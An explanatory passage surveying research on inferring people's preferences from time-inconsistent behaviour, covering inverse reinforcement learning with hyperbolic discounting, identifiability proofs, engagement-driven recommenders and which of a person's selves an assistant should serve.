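To infer preferences, Evans and colleagues treated five things as unknown: the agent's utilities, its beliefs about which restaurants are open, its type, k and α. The type determines whether the agent discounts at all and, if so, whether it is naive or sophisticated. They began with uniform probabilities over a bounded range for each unknown. Bayes' rule then multiplies the initial probability of each combination by the probability that such an agent would take the observed path, so combinations that make the path likely become more probable relative to the others.

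A well-informed agent that plans consistently would be unlikely to take Alice's path. If she wanted a donut, she could have gone to a closer shop selling the same ones, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking. The remaining explanations are a lot of random error or naive planning. If she is naive, the cafe must be worth more to her than a donut, or she would not have set off towards it. But it cannot be worth much more, or she would have walked past the donut shop when she reached it. With the numbers above, the cafe must be worth between 16.7 and 23.3.

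Beth's path requires an even narrower range, from about 21 to 23. Below that range she would go straight to the nearer donut shop, and above it she could trust herself on the short route. The limits depend on k, so a path alone isn't enough to infer both how much she values the cafe and how strongly she discounts.

Her path has another explanation if she may be misinformed. The longer route passes a noodle shop. If the shop is closed and she did not know this, she may have set out for noodles and settled for the cafe. The method assigns a probability to each explanation.

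Evans and colleagues then used three episodes in which the same agent ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once, by Beth's route. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, because the detour looks like an attempt to avoid temptation. This support is modest, but the probability rises if the model assumes from the start that large random errors are less likely.

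### What the human subjects concluded

Alice and Beth are invented, so they have no true preferences against which to check these results. Evans and colleagues instead asked people to interpret the same paths. Kumar (2016) describes human judgement as the "gold standard" for such inferences in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a project summary for the Future of Life Institute, which funded the work. People have long practice at guessing what others want in everyday situations, but agreement with them shows only that the method reproduces ordinary intuitions, which may be wrong. Evans and colleagues listed finding another standard as a priority for further work.

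In the first experiment, 120 subjects saw either Alice's path or Beth's and rated four explanations for it from 1 to 3. The highest-rated explanation for Alice's path was that she gave in to temptation, and for Beth's that she avoided it. However, the subjects already knew that the agent was well informed, and two earlier episodes had suggested that the agent preferred the cafe. The experiment therefore showed that people accept temptation as an explanation when they already have a good idea of the preference, but not that they can work out the preference from a lapse.

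In the second experiment, subjects wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's path and 40 for Beth's, without knowing whether the agent was well informed. False beliefs and simple preferences now outranked temptation. Subjects suggested, for example, that Alice did not know about the closer donut shop or liked the other one better, and that Beth had been hoping for noodles. The model gave the same three explanations the highest scores for each path. It ranked temptation lower because even an agent of the right type would take these paths only if its utilities fell within a narrow range.

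The third experiment used the three episodes with two donut meals and one cafe meal. Of 50 subjects, 54% thought that the agent preferred the cafe, close to the model's 0.59. Evans and colleagues reported a 95% interval of 7 points either way, which includes 50%. For 50 people, 7 points is about one standard error, so the usual 95% interval would run from roughly 40% to 68%. The subjects evidently did not all assume that the agent preferred whatever it chose most often, but guessing would be expected to give a similar result.

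### When the model of the person is wrong

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum soon afterward, Steinhardt and Evans examined what happens when IRL uses the wrong model of a person. In their example, someone has nine days to complete a tedious task and does it on the last day. Finishing early is slightly better, so a consistent person would do the task on the first day or not at all. After six days of waiting, a model that allows only for random error assigns a probability close to 1 that the person does not care about the task. When the person does it, the model treats the whole sequence as noise and returns to roughly its original estimate. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability that the person does not care.

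A model that includes one bias can still be wrong about what a person wants, because people also forget things, lack information and pursue plans that an observer cannot see. Steinhardt and Evans imagined someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth. A model in which the person enjoys boring work correctly predicts what they do on 99% of the days. A model that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong may predict less accurately, so choosing the more accurate model could favour the wrong account of what the person values. The mistake would become clear if a shortcut to the goal appeared and the person took it.

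Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman thought that some cases would remain unsettled even with unlimited data. In their example, a smoker called Bob would go on smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is sure he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking then predicts his choices in many situations, but it may still be false. One proposal they discussed was to give more weight to choices that people make after reflection, advice or a trial period, but they did not know how to turn this into a practical and safe algorithm.

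### Platforms that treat engagement as preference

Online platforms make a similar inference when they treat the time people spend on something as a measure of how much they value it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compared such a platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

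Their model replaces the discount function with two decision-makers inside each user. A far-sighted one decides whether to visit the platform and when to stop, but an impulsive one can keep the session going. Each item has a probability p of triggering the impulse to see another. After each item there is also a probability q that the far-sighted self still wants more. While it does, an item is worth v on average, and the time spent on any item costs W. The expected length of a session and its expected utility are

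T = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p),

S = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p).

The first term in each formula covers the items that the user wants, and the second covers those seen on impulse afterwards. If S would be negative, the user stays away altogether. Suppose that v = 2 and W = 1:

| Content | Items per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: p = 0, q = 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More compulsive: p = 0.5, q = 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
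| Highly compulsive: p = 0.8, q = 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| At the limit: p = 0.83, q = 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Past the limit: p = 0.9, q = 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| More interesting: p = 0, q = 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

A session of ten items can therefore give the user a utility of 10 or zero, and its length does not show which. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when a platform can vary only p, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero utility. If the platform makes its content any more compulsive, its most engaged users abruptly quit. The platform in this model has good intentions and maximises engagement only because it mistakes engagement for welfare, so removing the profit motive would not solve the problem.

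The model assumes that the far-sighted self's preferences are the real ones. This is easy to accept for the potato chips, but someone who wakes up regretting an evening of videos may have enjoyed it more than they admit.

### Adding a second source of evidence

Several later methods try to separate the two selves by combining engagement with other information. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) used the times at which people return to a platform. They assumed that a compulsive session makes another visit more likely only briefly, while a useful one has a lasting effect. They proved that, under this assumption and some mild conditions, enough data on return visits can separate the two influences. They tested the method only on synthetic data. They also excluded long-term addiction, so the method would give the wrong result for someone like the smoker, who comes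 back every day for years.

Ratings are another possibility. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) assumed that people give more weight to an item's lasting value when they rate it than when they choose it. Suppose that lasting value has a weight of 0.25 in choices and 0.75 in ratings, with immediate appeal making up the rest. An item that scores 6 in choices and 4 in ratings then has a lasting value of 3 and an appeal of 7. People may not watch the item with the most lasting value. One of the researchers, for example, once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. The recommender therefore does not simply offer whatever has the most lasting value.

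This method gave users more lasting value than recommenders based on clicks or ratings alone, in simulations and in a test using film ratings from MovieLens. But the MovieLens data don't record what people chose from a list of recommendations, so Anwar and colleagues simulated those choices. They also assumed that the ratings reflected only lasting value. The test therefore shows that the method works if its assumptions about people are right, but it doesn't establish that they are.

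A platform can also ask people directly what they want. *Recommended Selves* defends this on principle, citing Amartya Sen's argument from the 1970s that observers need introspection and discussion as well as choices to learn what people prefer. According to *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), people predict how they will rate unseen films more accurately than recommender systems do. The timing of the question may also matter. *RLHS* (2025) trained chatbots that advise consumers on feedback from evaluators who had first seen simulated outcomes of the advice. In simulations and experiments with people, this produced more useful advice than training on immediate reactions, and users remained highly satisfied.

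Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, stayed closer to the 2016 approach by changing the assumed planning process instead of adding another kind of evidence. In their model, how far ahead people look can vary with the situation. It correctly predicted 64.7% of actions in a simulated road-crossing task with 52 participants, against 54.9% for a standard IRL method. In a driving task with 47 participants, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. But a program that copied people's behaviour without inferring any reward predicted better in both tasks, at 68.9% and 79.4%.

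The inferred reward did at least differ from participants' behaviour, favouring stepping forward over standing still in all ten types of road situation even though participants more often stood still in six. Kim and colleagues compared the inferred planning depth with questionnaires on anxiety and impulsivity, but did not compare the inferred reward with what participants said they were trying to do. Limited foresight also differs from present bias, since someone can fail to look ahead without making a plan and later abandoning it.

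Users can also try to correct the inference themselves. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) modelled people who decide rationally whether to open an item but lose control of how long they stay. If tempting videos hold someone for ten minutes and useful ones for five, an engagement-maximising algorithm will offer the useful ones only if that person opens fewer than half of the tempting ones. Refusing a tempting video sacrifices some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so it is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead. Shirali showed that a signal of disinterest that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, can greatly reduce the foresight users need.

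## How far behaviour can reveal a time-inconsistent agent's preferences

The methods above all assume some model of how people plan. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without one. They described a person by a reward function and a planner, which is the rule that turns rewards into behaviour, biases included. They proved that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

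Someone who smokes every day might be rational and like smoking. They might instead hate smoking and always choose the worst option available, or have no preferences and smoke out of routine. Watching them for longer doesn't show which explanation is right, because each can match whatever they do next.

Mindermann and Armstrong argued that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, fails here. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and planner together. Any such program must contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour, and one that just lists the behaviour and sets every reward to zero is barely longer than that minimum. Describing the smoker who hates smoking takes hardly more code than describing the one who likes it, since the only changes are a minus sign in the reward and another in the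 planner. A realistic account is probably longer than the list, because it also records which actions were mistakes. Program length depends on the programming language, but they argued that the problem arises in any reasonable one.

An observer therefore needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about rewards or planning that observation cannot supply. People often agree on when someone is acting irrationally, so they presumably share some of these assumptions. The β-δ model could serve as one such assumption. It rules out interpreting the smoker as someone who seeks out the worst option, but it still leaves a lot undetermined.

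### Estimating β when the costs are unknown

A person may finish a task at the last minute because of present bias. A consistent person may also wait, because the cost of doing the task varies from day to day and they hope for an easier day. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, proved that an observer who does not know the costs cannot tell these two reasons apart.

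Suppose two people must each do a task within three days, and both have δ = 1. One is time-consistent, and on any day the task gives them a disutility of 0, 3 or 9 with equal probability. The other has β = 0.5, and the possible disutilities are 0, 3 and 27.

| | Consistent person | Person with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted cost of waiting on day 2 | 4 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Weighted cost of waiting on day 1 | 2.33 | 0.5 × 4.33 = 2.17 |

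On day 1, both people do the task only if it costs 0. On day 2, they also do it if it costs 3, and on day 3 they must do it whatever it costs. Both therefore have a 1/3 chance of finishing on day 1 and, if they don't, a 2/3 chance of finishing on day 2. They behave the same because the present-biased person gives the future half as much weight but faces higher possible future costs. This holds whether the present-biased person is naive or sophisticated.

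Heidhues and Strack's general result covers any number of days, provided that the payoff from doing the task comes from the same unknown distribution each day. The probability that someone who has not yet done the task will do it that day then never falls as the deadline approaches. Any such pattern is consistent with every value of β, whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive.

Economists usually estimate β by assuming that the distribution of payoffs has a particular shape. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, the person is time-consistent (β = 1) and the payoffs are uniformly distributed. An analyst who knows the payoffs' mean and variance but assumes one of four other common shapes estimates β at between 0.56 and 0.82, depending on the shape.

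Extra deadlines seem to help little in practice in identifying present bias. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023), in *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, simulated people with a fine to pay, such as a parking ticket, whose penalty rises after 20, 40 and 60 days. Simulated people with β = 0.8 behaved almost exactly like time-consistent people once the range of possible effort costs was about a quarter narrower.

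Other kinds of data are more useful. Heidhues and Strack considered an observer who also learns each day how much the person would pay to keep the option of doing the task later. In their example, five days of such data are consistent with any β from 0.82 to 1.28, even if the observer knows that δ = 1. Twenty days of data narrow β to a small range, but only if the observer knows δ.

Changing the options can reveal whether someone is naive. *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination* (Freeman, 2016) showed that an additional opportunity to act can change when people act even if they don't use it. Take the film coupon discussed earlier, with β = 1/2. If the choice is between a film worth 3 in week 1 and one worth 8 in week 3, a sophisticated person waits for the 8. Adding a film worth 5 in week 2 makes them take the 3, because they foresee that they would take the 5 instead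 of waiting for the 8. A naive person offered only the 3 and the 5 takes the 3. If the 8 is added, they skip the 3, planning to wait for the 8, but then take the 5. Only a sophisticated person can act earlier because of an added option they don't use, and only a naive person can act later because of one.

Some economists have obtained more positive results for sophisticated people. Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, proved that changes in behaviour over a finite number of periods can identify β, δ and the utilities together. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses exclusion restrictions, typically assumptions that some circumstance affects a person's prospects but not their current utility. These restrictions reduce the possible values of β and δ to the solutions of a set of polynomial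 equations. Neither result contradicts Heidhues and Strack, who dropped an assumption they point out such models normally make, that the distribution of the random part of utility is known.

### Inferring rewards when β is known

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) assumes an observer with far more information. The observer knows the person's discount function, how random their choices are, and whether they are naive or sophisticated. The observer also knows how each action changes the situation and the exact probability that the person takes each action in every situation. Only the rewards are unknown. The environment is episodic, meaning that every course of action ends within a fixed number of steps.

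In Skalse and Abate's example, someone can buy a gym membership, which has a reward of −1, or go home for 0. A member can then exercise, which has a reward of −16 and brings benefits worth 30 in the following period, or go home for 0. Skalse and Abate used the hyperbola 1/(1+t), but β = 0.5 and δ = 1 produce the same behaviour. With these values, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 + 0.5 × (−16 + 30) = 6 before joining. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1, so the member prefers to go home for 0.

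A naive person joins but then goes home without exercising, while a sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. Skalse and Abate add a resolute person, who sticks to the plan that looked best at the start, and so joins and exercises. With exponential discounting, all three would do the same thing.

Cara and Dan are both naive. Cara has the rewards just described. Dan enjoys being a member, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no later benefit from it.

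| | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | −1 | 6 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Later benefits of exercise | 30 | 0 |
| Score for joining | −1 + 0.5 × 14 = 6 | 6 |
| Score for exercising, once at the gym | −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1 | −1 |
| Long-run value of exercising, once a member | 14 | −1 |

Behaviour depends only on the scores, so Cara and Dan behave identically. With softmax choices and α = 1, each joins 99.8% of the time and, once a member, exercises 27% of the time. No amount of data from this gym could tell them apart. But Cara's long-run interest, calculated without β, is to exercise, and Dan's is to go home.

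### Why the long-run ranking is lost

The same ambiguity is harmless when people discount exponentially. Adding the same amount to the score of every action in a situation does not affect which one a person chooses. For an exponential discounter, the corresponding change in rewards is potential shaping. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ to each situation and adds

δΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

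to the reward for moving between them. Along any path these additions cancel, apart from the number for the starting point, so every plan keeps its rank. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard theorem that behaviour in a single environment identifies rewards only up to such changes. An observer who picks the wrong reward function from this set will still find the right policy for that environment.

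Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for naive and sophisticated people with any discount function. Behaviour identifies their rewards up to shifts in the scores, but there is no longer a simple formula for the corresponding changes in rewards, so one has to work them out backwards from the end. In the gym example, cutting Cara's later benefits from 30 to 0 changes no choice at that stage, because there is nothing left to decide. To keep the score for exercising at −1, its reward must rise from −16 to −1. Membership then leads to nothing worth having, so the reward for joining must rise from −1 to 6, which makes Cara's rewards the same as Dan's.

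Their Theorem 9 shows that such a rival exists in nearly every episodic environment. The environment needs only one choice that affects the probability of reaching some later situation in which the episode has not yet ended. If a person gives the next period a weight other than γ, then for any reward function there is another that produces exactly the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting at γ. A β-δ discounter gives the next period a weight of βδ, which differs from δ whenever β is below 1, so the theorem applies with γ = δ, the long-run discount factor.

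The proof adds 1 to the reward for reaching a carefully chosen situation and subtracts 1/(βδ) from the reward for whatever the person does next. When the person chooses whether to go there, the two adjustments are worth 1 − βδ/(βδ) = 0 in total, so their behaviour doesn't change. Without β, the adjustments are worth 1 − 1/β, or −1 if β = 0.5. Scaling both up can therefore make the situation's long-run value arbitrarily low, and reversing their signs can make it arbitrarily high.

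Sophisticated people's preferences are no easier to infer from their behaviour. If Cara were sophisticated, she would usually stay at home, with scores of −1 for joining and −1 for exercising. Someone with rewards of −1 for joining, −1 for exercising and no later benefits has the same scores. Cara would gain from a way to make herself exercise, but the other person is right to avoid the gym.

### What could narrow the possibilities

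The theorem shows that a rival reward function exists, but not that it is plausible. Few people would enjoy buying a membership as much as Dan does. If an observer knows that joining only costs money and has a reward of −1, Dan is ruled out, and the score of 6 must come from what the person expects afterwards. Half the long-run value of exercising must then be 7, so the full value is 14. Together with the score of −1 at the gym, this gives the original rewards of −16 and 30.

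A rough estimate of the later benefits may also be enough to tell whether exercise is in the person's long-run interest. The score at the gym implies that the disutility of exercising is 1 plus half its later benefits, so the benefits outweigh it if they are worth more than 2.

General assumptions about what reward functions look like are riskier. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes sparsity, roughly that most entries are zero, to help identify rewards that change over time. But a simple preference for fewer non-zero rewards would favour Dan, who has two, over Cara, who has three.

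Observing someone in several environments also helps. Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, cite a proof that two suitably different environments can be enough when discounting is exponential. They also give conditions under which an investor's behaviour identifies both utilities and a more general set of time weights. However, these weights are attached to fixed dates, such as the year a child starts college, so the investor has no reason to abandon the plan, as in Strotz's birthday case.

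For a β-δ discounter, the most useful second environment is one where the person chooses earlier. Suppose members must decide today whether to take tomorrow's class and cannot cancel. The effort and the benefits are then both in the future, so β multiplies both. Booking is worth 0.5 × 14 = 7 to Cara and −0.5 to Dan, so their behaviour now differs.

Demand for a commitment device could provide similar evidence, although *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions* reports no earlier work that formally uses it to identify such models. A lack of demand does not show that someone is time-consistent or naive. Heidhues and Strack showed that when payoffs come from the same distribution each day, even a sophisticated present-biased person never wants an earlier deadline, because it leaves fewer chances of an easy day.

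An observer can also ask people what they want, but answering is itself behaviour, so Mindermann and Armstrong's problem still applies. The observer has to assume something about when people know and report their own preferences. No number of answers can establish that assumption, though it may be reasonable.

### When a bias makes choices more informative

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that irrationality can also make people's preferences easier to infer. A simulated driver who plans well behaves the same way whether they prefer high or low speeds. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they like speed and stays in lane if they do not, so their behaviour reveals their preference.

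Chan and colleagues then tested several biases in twenty small, randomly generated environments, using simulated people whose true rewards they knew. When the observer modelled the bias correctly, every type except one based on prospect theory led, at some strength, to more accurate inferences than rational behaviour did. An observer who treated biased people as rational apart from random error could end up with less accurate beliefs than one who ignored their behaviour and kept their initial beliefs. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one who assumed only random error.

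The gym example shows how a lapse can be informative. Suppose an observer knows that joining costs 1 and exercising costs 16, but not how much the person values the later benefits. If a consistent person joins and exercises, the observer learns only that the benefits are worth more than 17 to them. If a naive person with β = 0.5 joins and then goes home, the benefits must be worth at least 18, or they would not have joined, and at most 32, or they would have exercised. Alice's detour to the donut shop similarly put both a lower and an upper limit on the value of the cafe.

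This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem because the two studies consider different sets of reward functions. In the random environments, Chan and colleagues' observer considered only 64 reward functions, with rewards only in three known situations. The alternatives in the theorem come from a much larger set, so the observer may have excluded them from the start. Chan and colleagues' hyperbolic formula also differs from β-δ, so their numbers don't show how informative β-δ behaviour would be. The error from using the wrong model is more worrying in practice, given how much estimates of β vary with the kind of reward and the method.

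### Which preferences should an assistant serve?

Even an observer who knew all of Cara's rewards would have to decide what counts as helping her. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) consider AI systems whose operators owe users the kind of loyalty a doctor or trustee owes. Such a system would have to assess its users' best interests and act on them. It would still need a way to decide what is best for someone who wants to exercise tomorrow but never today.

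The table shows how each of Cara's selves values the possible outcomes, counting only present and future rewards.

| Outcome | Self deciding whether to join | Self at the gym | Self enjoying the benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Join, then go home | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Join and exercise | 6 | −1 | 30 |

One view is that an assistant should serve Cara's long-run preferences, setting β to 1, and would therefore get her to exercise. The best argument for this is that Cara agrees whenever the choice is not immediate. Only her self at the gym disagrees, and even that self would choose exercise for next week. The argument also applies to hyperbolic discounting, since Skalse and Abate proved that if one plan is better than another without discounting, a hyperbolic discounter also prefers it when looking from far enough ahead.

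Others would side with the present self. The self at the gym has to do the exercise, and earlier selves may find it easy to approve of effort they won't have to make. Only the present self can give or withdraw consent, and an assistant that overrides a refusal because of what the person wanted last week can justify almost any interference. Siding with the present self is also more practical, because behaviour identifies how strongly that self prefers one action to another, while long-run interests depend on further assumptions. But serving the present self cannot mean granting every request. Cara joins the gym because she wrongly expects to exercise, so an assistant should at least warn her.

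A more cautious rule is to act only where all selves agree, which avoids having to decide which of them is the real Cara. This rules out joining and then going home, since staying at home is better for the self who pays and no worse for the others. It does not recommend exercise, because the self at the gym loses 1. However, an assistant may be able to find an arrangement that all the selves prefer. If Cara could move 4 units of the later benefits to the day of the exercise, perhaps as a treat that she pays for afterwards, the three selves would value exercising at 6, 1 and 26, so all of them would prefer it to staying at home. The drawback of requiring unanimity is that every self has a veto, so a smoker will never quit if the present self vetoes quitting every evening.

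The long-run view has the strongest claim when people disagree with themselves only at the moment of acting. Past behaviour is also least reliable as a guide to that view, and an assistant that mistook Dan for Cara would push him into exercise that does him no good. Asking people to make binding choices in advance would reduce that risk, because Cara would book tomorrow's class and Dan would not. If someone has made no such choice, an assistant has a much weaker case for overruling them, but it can still warn them about a membership they are unlikely to use.
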